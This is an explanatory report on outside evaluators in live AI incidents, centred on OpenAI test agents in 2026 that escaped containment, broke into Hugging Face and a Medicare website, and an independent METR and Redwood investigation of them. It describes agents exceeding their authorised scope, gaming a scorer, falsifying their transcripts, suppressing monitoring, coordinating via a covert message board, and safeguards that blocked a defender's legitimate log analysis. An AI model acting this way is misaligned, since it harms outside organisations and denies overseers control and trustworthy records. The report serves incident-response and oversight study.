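# External evaluators and red-team partners during a live AI incident

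## What outside evaluators do and what makes an incident live

External evaluators are people and organisations that examine an AI system from outside the company that built it. They usually work before a model's release, when a developer such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude) lets them test what the model can do and how it misbehaves. In the summer of 2026, both companies also called in evaluators after something had gone wrong. Security firms, government bodies, charities and the organisations that suffered the harm may all work on the same incident, with different employers and purposes.

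An incident at OpenAI is an example of the situations outside evaluators may face. On 5 July 2026, an alert led the company's incident responders to an internal server that had stopped working the night before. The server ran Artifactory, a program that distributes software packages. OpenAI's agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) relied on it during tests in which they were not supposed to have unrestricted internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands, which meant an intruder had administrator control of the server. They took it offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and tests of the models' hacking skills resumed on 7 July.

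The leaders of the response had missed the importance of the messages that agents in separate test runs had been leaving for one another on the server. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Taking the server down was sensible given what the responders knew, but they were gambling that they knew enough when they restarted the tests two days later.

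### The stages of an incident

Security staff already distinguish events from incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an "event" as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. An "incident" is an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or a security policy. This definition suits a break-in, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself, because no computer system is in danger.

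An AI incident is live from the first sign of a failure until the harm has stopped, its extent is known, and the system is safely back in use or withdrawn. By that definition, OpenAI's incident was still live on 7 July. The server was up, but nobody had yet established the extent of the harm.

The work inside that period falls into seven stages, and the server episode went through all of them in eleven days. Detection came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Triage means deciding how serious a sign is and who should deal with it. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and noted the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Containment, which means stopping the harm or its spread, did not happen until the shutdown on 5 July. Investigation, which establishes what happened, what it reached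 and why, had barely begun. Notification came on 6 July, when OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, about the flaw. For the repair, OpenAI removed a password that many test runs had shared and blocked the vulnerable parts of the server. Restoration followed on 7 July.

So the stages overlap, and a company can finish the last one when it has hardly started the fourth. Nelson and colleagues observe that older guidance could treat response as a separate job, usually over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They advise sharing lessons as soon as somebody identifies them. Someone at OpenAI knew on 27 June that agents were writing to one another, but that knowledge did not shape the decisions of 5 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

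### Who the outsiders are

It helps to sort outsiders by whom they serve and what they hand over at the end.

| Outsider | Whom it serves | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic responder | The company that hires it, often through lawyers | A reconstruction of the breach and advice on closing it |
| Independent evaluator | The public, or its own research aims | Its own conclusions about how the AI system behaved |
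| Red-team partner | The developer that commissions the tests | Attacks, test environments and lists of weaknesses |
| Government institute | Ministers, regulators or legislators | Tests and technical advice |
| Affected organisation | Its own users and customers | Logs from the receiving end and repairs to its own systems |
| Specialist charity | The people whom the failure puts at risk | Judgement about which outputs do harm, and routes to help |
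| Unpaid researcher | Nobody, by contract | Reports of flaws, for the company or for everyone |

OpenAI used several kinds of outside help at once. The security firm CrowdStrike, a forensic responder, assisted the company's outside lawyers, which can keep some of the work from being disclosed in court. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studied the agents' behaviour. They published their own conclusions in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. JFrog, whose product the agents had exploited, helped OpenAI reproduce the flaws and check the patches, which no evaluator could have supplied. It had no particular reason to investigate why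 the models behaved as they did.

Public bodies can sometimes test AI models without the developer's invitation. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at a senator's request and obtained information useful for planning attacks from all four. OpenAI replied that the tests had taken place months earlier on an older version. Such a delay matters little for legislation, but a responder deciding today whether to withdraw a model needs faster results.

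A charity that works with suicidal people knows things about talking with someone in crisis that a security firm has no reason to know. Unpaid researchers often have access only to the public product and the transcripts users post. Because they have signed no agreement with the company, they are free to publish but may have no protection if it bans or sues them.

One organisation often holds two of these roles. METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An investigator who already knows the developer and its models can save days of work, but also has a working relationship to protect.

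Accenture's position is more awkward. Anthropic has named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator, meaning one with standing access inside the company before any incident, and pays it directly. The two firms have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

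### How incident work differs from testing before release

An evaluator who tests a model before release chooses the tasks, runs them as often as the budget allows and can start again if a run goes wrong. An evaluator who joins during an incident has to work with one sequence of events that nobody designed.

Evidence is lost over time, partly because containment destroys it. Rebuilding a server removes an intruder's foothold along with the traces that a forensic responder would want, so OpenAI's staff preserved the old storage first. Leaving traces in place is also dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to preserve evidence by moving it somewhere the models cannot reach.

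The facts are in dispute, starting with the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a bad action does not by itself prove misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It adds that researchers who looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. It calls the follow-up work "model forensics".

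The same runs in Anthropic's incidents can be interpreted in two ways. According to an account relayed by TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise, and in that account failed containment was mainly to blame. The configuration error explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why one model, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that it had probably reached a real production system.

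Even how to count incidents is contentious. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the number refers to cases in which, by the state's account, OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, so it is not a count of confirmed attacks.

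The harm may continue while responders study an incident. A tester who needs another week before release can ask the developer to delay, but another week of studying an incident may mean another week of intrusions or of conversations with vulnerable users. The responder therefore has to act on a partial answer and revise it later.

Lawyers also get involved early. On 29 September, eleven weeks after the breach, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group is seeking a court order but no money, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California also sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed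 signs that its agents had escaped. The company says he has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the state's claims when the suit was reported.

What an outside evaluator publishes may now have legal consequences. In his complaint, Bonta puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700, the figure that Wijk and colleagues had published in August. Whether or not the state took the figure from them, a company's lawyers will read the next evaluator's draft knowing that its contents could end up in a complaint.

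### Three settings of failure

An AI system can fail while customers are using it, while the developer's own staff are using it, or during a test that reaches real outside systems. OpenAI has faced claims about all three, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) touches on each.

At least eight states had already sued over ChatGPT, the deployed product, alleging that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and suicide. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. For internal use, Bonta cites an October 2026 OpenAI disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents belong to the third setting.

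Who can see the failure depends largely on the setting. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but only the company holds the private conversations in which it did harm. When an internal agent tampers with monitoring, outsiders may learn of it only if the company tells them. When a model escapes a test environment, the developer and the organisation it hit both have records, and a red-team partner may have them too. The security firm Irregular ran the environment from which Claude escaped, so it held evidence about an incident in which it had a stake.

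The setting also limits what anyone can conclude from an incident. OpenAI stresses that the models in its July tests ran without the safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that its products have. It argues that the production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe, though that is the company's own assessment. The test conditions did differ from those of its products, and several of the best-documented incidents of 2026 began as internal tests, so applying their lessons to a failing consumer product requires some care.

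### Records, models and missing safeguards

Most of an evaluator's evidence is transcripts. A transcript records the instructions a model received in one run, the actions it took, what it produced and sometimes its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before or between actions. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the chains of thought. These showed, as a log of commands could not have, that the agents wrongly believed the test's automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer.

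That belief gave the agents a reason to falsify the record, and they looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran, though all the disguising they saw was small in scale. This is still an unusual problem for an investigator, whose main evidence comes from software that had tried to alter it.

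A transcript can show what a model did and what reasons it wrote down, but investigators have to run the model to find out whether it would do the same again, or whether a small change in the instructions would have stopped it. They need the right checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training, because developers keep many checkpoints and these can behave differently. OpenAI reported that all workloads on the family of internal models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another checkpoint from the family in light use and stopped it on 29 July. It has since isolated these checkpoints in restricted storage, which reduces the danger but also makes them harder for outsiders to study.

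For the July tests, OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous activity and block it. Developers do this because they want to know a model's full ability before they decide what protection the product needs, and a model that refuses to attempt a break-in doesn't reveal whether it could succeed. With the classifiers off, containment depends entirely on the isolation of the test environment.

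### Access, confidentiality and scope

How useful an outsider is depends on three terms, which the company largely sets. The first is access, meaning what the outsider may see, run and ask. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without that access, an evaluator can describe an incident well but may still have to guess at its cause.

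Confidentiality limits what outside evaluators may tell anyone else. Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data for a November 2026 report on how fast the company's research is accelerating, then removed a good deal from the published text. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take more of the report on trust.

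An investigation's scope is the set of questions, dates, systems and records it may cover. OpenAI set the period for its evaluators at 26 June to 13 July, which includes the start of the server compromise on 26 June and its discovery by OpenAI staff on 5 July. But almost all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed date from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope, so they could not judge whether restarting the tests on 7 July was reasonable.

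## Dividing the first response between staff and outsiders

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face's staff knew the most about the attack on their company, but they did not know whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI was running the agents, but its staff did not know the agents had attacked anyone. On 20 July, partly by luck, the two companies discovered that they were dealing with the same incident.

In the first days of an incident, someone has to stop the system, preserve the records, find out how far the harm reached, warn the people affected, explain why the system behaved as it did and check the repair. A developer's own staff can do some of these jobs fastest but are badly placed to do others.

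### From the restart to the match

After agents regained internet access on 8 July, they searched for anything that might help them with ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could read them. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers the next day, a Saturday. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on a single part of those servers to administrator-level control of several clusters in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

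Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses AI models to sort its security alerts, and a pattern across several alerts revealed the break-in. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. They could tell that an autonomous system had attacked them, but not which model it used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

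OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's internal systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigators knew an attacker had taken them. Its staff had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

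### Stopping the system

Only OpenAI's staff could end the test runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An outside firm would first have needed time to find them.

People who can stop a system quickly may not do so. After the alert on 19 July, five and a half hours passed before the first steps to stop the runs. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI's staff had also had earlier chances to act. One came around 26 May, a month before the alert of 27 June, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

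OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for alerts from the software that monitors its models' reasoning. Staff on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Had this rule been applied to the alert of 19 July, it would have stopped the runs about two hours before the agents reached those secrets.

Bringing in more outsiders would not have helped contain this attack. Nobody had asked Wijk and colleagues, the evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, to help with containment, and they started work at OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July, nine days after the company had contained the attack.

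Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own servers before OpenAI knew they had been there. But it could not end the runs, and by 19 July agents were breaking further into OpenAI's infrastructure. An outside organization attacked by an AI system can block access to its own servers, but it depends on the developer to shut the system down.

A developer can switch off an internal test without cutting off any customers. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use is a harder decision, and staff may want outside advice on it, but only they can carry it out.

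### Preserving records and finding the extent

Staff can also save evidence the fastest, because they know where the logs are and how soon the system will overwrite them. But outsiders have to trust them to have saved everything. OpenAI reports that its responders preserved the compromised server's storage on 5 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a video of OpenAI's conference talk on the incident, lists deleting the agents' messages among the company's steps after the outage. Both accounts could be right, since staff can copy a disk before they clear a server, but an investigator who arrives weeks later has no easy way to check.

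The later messages raise a similar problem because OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, after agents had held administrator rights over the server. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out. There would be less doubt if a forensic firm had taken its own copy within hours of the alert.

Neither company could have found the full extent of the harm alone. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of its findings. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They concluded that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested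 a connection with the hacking test.

OpenAI could see what its agents had done elsewhere. By 28 July, its staff had found that agents had used exposed credentials during the same incident to get into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face could have traced some of that activity from the logs it had recovered, but it had no way to search OpenAI's other runs.

According to OpenAI (2026), the forensic responder CrowdStrike joined early in the response to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done on both networks and to third parties. An outside check is useful because responders who have already missed something may miss it again when they review their own work. But OpenAI does not say which of its findings CrowdStrike confirmed or corrected. Hugging Face's reconstruction carries more weight because it is public and comes from the company that was attacked, although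 Hugging Face also has a reputation to protect and customers to reassure.

Outside suppliers' services can also fail when a responder needs them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because real attack commands look much the same whether an attacker or a defender submits them. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and reports finishing in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

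### Warning the people affected

OpenAI's staff told Hugging Face about the attack the same day they understood that their agents had carried it out. Hugging Face had also moved quickly, advising its users on 16 July to replace their access tokens. This was three days after the last attacker action it recorded, and it was still working out whether the attack had affected customer data.

OpenAI was much slower to warn the Australian government. During an internal test in June, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. When the agent could not get the information it was looking for, it broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from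 emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

The break-in took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's staff found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it about 35 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

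Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the break-in. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the break-in, but OpenAI could not have reported the break-in before finding it. The 29 days between 12 August and the email are harder to defend. By Albanese's account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that its protocols "were not up to scratch here".

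It was reasonable for OpenAI to check the facts, but Services Australia, which owns the website, could have helped. Its security staff began validating the report on Monday 14 September and had confirmed the flaw by the next day. Their task was easier than OpenAI's, because OpenAI also had to establish what its agent had read. Still, a short provisional warning in August would have let both organisations work at the same time. Until the agency heard about the flaw, anyone else who found it could presumably have used it.

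The Australian side lost time as well. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Five days passed before the agency reported the breach to the national cyber security centre. OpenAI could have avoided much of this delay by telephoning a named official or alerting the centre at the same time.

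OpenAI's own staff found and reported the breach, and none of this shows that the company tried to hide it. But OpenAI also decided how certain it needed to be and how long the victim could wait, and nobody outside the company could hurry it.

### Explaining the behaviour

An early explanation has to come from staff, because responders need a working theory before they can choose what to shut down. On 21 July OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and willing to break into Hugging Face to get the answers. Hugging Face had come to much the same view from its own logs. But after reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because locking up the answers would stop agents from stealing them but do little about agents trying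 to fool the scorer.

OpenAI's staff investigated the models' training, which was outside the evaluators' scope. They found that cheating had increased over the training runs that helped to produce the main model in the attack. They also found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that being unable to solve tasks was a significant reason the agents started probing their surroundings.

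Staff know more about how a model came to behave as it did, but outsiders are more credible when the explanation embarrasses the company. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to conduct investigations into such behavior, or at least to review them. A review takes less of everyone's time, but the reviewers start from the company's explanation and may never look for another.

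A full explanation of the incident can usually wait until the system has stopped, as long as the records survive, but whoever decides whether to restart it needs at least a rough explanation first.

### Checking the repair

JFrog helped OpenAI check its patches and also released a corrected version of Artifactory to all its customers.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) claims that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. JFrog does not say which event it means, and the post partly advertises the company's own speed. If it was counting from 5 July, the system would have been fully patched by 7 July. Agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt server by 8 July, using a separate flaw that nobody had known about and that no available patch would have fixed.

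OpenAI had some evidence that the repair was working. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. About 35 hours later, one succeeded. Failed attempts show that particular routes are closed, and a vendor validating a patch confirms the same thing. To find out whether other routes are open, somebody has to attack the server as persistently as the agents did. A red-team partner or the developer's own models could do that before the tests resume. OpenAI is now building automated attacks on its research systems for this purpose. But a company that wants to restart its tests has an interest in the result, so an outside check is also worth having.

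### Whether staff could have managed alone

Better in-house work would arguably have been enough. OpenAI's staff ended the runs, preserved most of the evidence and found the Medicare breach without being told about it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, better monitoring in early July would have done more good than any outside investigator. But the estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company made it after it knew what to look for.

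The missed warnings count against the argument, but they don't prove that outsiders would have done better. A consultant hired on 5 July would have relied on information from the same staff who had missed the warnings. The consultant might have asked what else the agents had been doing, and would have had less reason than the staff to want the tests running again two days later. This might have helped, but nobody can show that it would have prevented the attack.

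The case for outsiders is stronger where staff lacked information. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already detected the break-in and started to contain it, and Hugging Face's evidence confirmed the connection. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff found the breach but went four weeks without talking to the people who could have helped them check it.

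Outside help takes up staff time and can be slow. The evaluators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during what they called an "unusually busy period", and other staff had to collect data for them. They came back twice after their first visit, partly because the first set of transcripts was incomplete, and published on 26 August, more than five weeks after containment. A developer that waited for their conclusions before acting would have made the harm worse.

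The evaluators also created a security risk. To analyse the attack, they needed a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents devising attacks. OpenAI had good reason to provide these, and the evaluators worked on its premises, which limited the danger. But the material could leak from any firm that holds a copy, so a company should not give everything to every outside firm that helps.

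The division of labour below follows from these cases. It keeps outsiders from delaying the shutdown and brings them in early when they hold evidence or when the company would otherwise be checking its own work.

| Job | Who is faster | Who is better informed | Who is more credible | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Staff | Staff, about the AI system; the affected organisation, about its own servers | The affected organisation, on whether the attack has stopped | Staff act at once, without waiting for outside approval |
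| Preserve records | Staff | Staff | A forensic responder with its own copy | Staff save everything before any rebuild; the forensic responder takes a copy the same day |
| Find the extent | Each organisation, on its own systems | Neither alone | The affected organisation and a forensic responder | Compare evidence as soon as a victim is suspected |
| Warn victims | Staff, once they find the breach | Staff, about what the system did; the victim, about what was at stake | The affected organisation or a government cyber agency | Staff send a provisional warning to a named person and correct it later |
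| Explain the behaviour | Staff, for a working theory | Staff, about training | An independent evaluator | Staff guide containment; evaluators start once the system has stopped |
| Check the repair | The software's vendor, for known flaws | The vendor, about its code; a red-team partner, about other ways in | A red-team partner | The vendor validates the patch and the red-team partner attacks the system before it restarts |

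## An independent investigation inside OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR arrived at OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July 2026 with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They planned to stay until 31 July, but they returned on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. They substantially rewrote their report after each return and published it on 26 August. OpenAI's staff were still working out what had happened during the attack on Hugging Face, so the visitors had no finished account to check.

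### The seven questions

The two sides agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them only for testing or intend to release them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order did they take them?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
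5. Did the agents try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together to a significant degree, and how?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed a day earlier in a post on investigating AI behaviour after an incident. OpenAI asked for the seventh. All seven concern the agents and their test. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

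According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The agents were instructed to break into a target program through one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

The seventh question was worth asking, although it suited OpenAI because the models look less alarming if a faulty test drove them to misbehave. The researchers who built the test, ExploitGym, estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. The investigators concluded that impossible tasks pushed agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and OpenAI's own count of tasks that no model has ever solved is consistent with that conclusion. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some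 with budgets large enough to run for days, which gave the cheating time to grow.

### How three people read a thousand transcripts

The investigators worked from two sets of records. One was OpenAI's copy of the message board that agents had improvised on the company's package server. It contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut up to share. Reassembled, the 1.2 million entries made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and the investigators believe a few thousand more messages are among the entries they could not classify. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the remaining 18.8 million entries. These did not look like deliberate communication, though most seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tests.

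The other set was the transcripts, about 1,300 by the end, all with the agents' chains of thought. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, most of them during the first visit, about how they interpreted the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The second subject turned out to be at least as important as the first.

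Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These "analysis agents" made twelve passes over the full set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to alert them. In each pass the model picked out relevant entries, explained them and scored their importance from one to five. Another agent then read the highest-scoring examples along with a random selection and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and some parts of the transcripts, usually ones an analysis agent had found for them.

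They also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by checking the computer's date, and estimated the times in between. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from their neighbours, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes. But estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be hours out. The sequence of the attack is therefore fairly reliable, but claims about which agent had an idea first are less so.

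### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the full set of 1.2 million entries late on the last day. In their first draft, sent to OpenAI on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the data or how much was missing.

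OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the flaws that the agents had used. This was a sensible way to find intruders quickly but a poor way to learn why they intruded, because it missed agents that had helped plan the cheating and left few traces of the break-in. A sampling check on the second visit suggested that most of the attack's activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that they contained roughly 30% of it.

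The investigators had already proposed a broader set of data on 3 August. They had also offered to go ahead with the data they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because reconstructing the complete data would have taken much longer. The 7 August draft still included a warning that the report might be missing important events. On 12 August OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a fuller set of data it had since collected.

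The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators already had some of them. OpenAI used a much simpler rule to choose this set, taking every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript included the message board's address and the agents' message marker. The rule didn't depend on a theory of the attack, so the resulting set was less likely to confirm one.

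The new transcripts changed the report substantially. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They had often seen the word "PHASEONE" in messages and had taken it for a stage of some large project. With almost all the transcripts, they could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that PHASEONE was usually the name of an agent, one of the main organisers on the board.

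They also discovered on the third visit that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. A report published after the second visit would have left out both the chief organiser and the tampering.

The investigators could not fetch data themselves and had to ask for it. In each draft, they could write what was missing and how this weakened their conclusions. This worked here because OpenAI checked the criticism, found it was right and collected more transcripts. A less willing company could have collected nothing more and let them publish with the caveat.

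### What the agents did

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help on the package server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the server.

Each agent's task was to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove it had broken into the target. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task in the test without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they held back because they mistakenly believed, based on the academic paper about ExploitGym, that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Agents that had already seen their computed flag described themselves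 as "poisoned".

From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began, most of the activity on the board was about making cheating look legitimate. Much of it was an attempt to get past a check that OpenAI was not running. Agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones, interfere with the scoring or alter the records of what they had done.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. One agent, PHASEONE10841, handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. While it was active, the newer agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result, and one was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

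Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, even with much longer runs. They also note that the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period studied, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

The attack on Hugging Face began as part of this work. Agents hoped to find records there of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, others quickly joined. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. About 700 agents joined in total, and on the afternoon of 11 July roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

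At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an external process killed the runs, but do not know what it was. Activity had therefore already fallen substantially when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. If the coordinators had kept running, its staff might have found the attack much harder to stop.

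### Why the agents attacked

The investigators studied motives by having analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
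| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two rows are too close to support a firm conclusion. When an analysis agent chose one main motive for each agent, it put about 60% of them under understanding the scorer or obtaining its code, and about 30% under finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

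The better evidence is that an answer key would have been of little use to the agents. They could already compute the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They lacked a way to satisfy the check they imagined. Most were therefore probably after the scorer, though a sizeable minority may still have been looking for answers.

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few held back. One refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a peer objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get past security. These concerns rarely changed what agents did, and the agent that objected to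 the email had itself supplied the stolen credentials.

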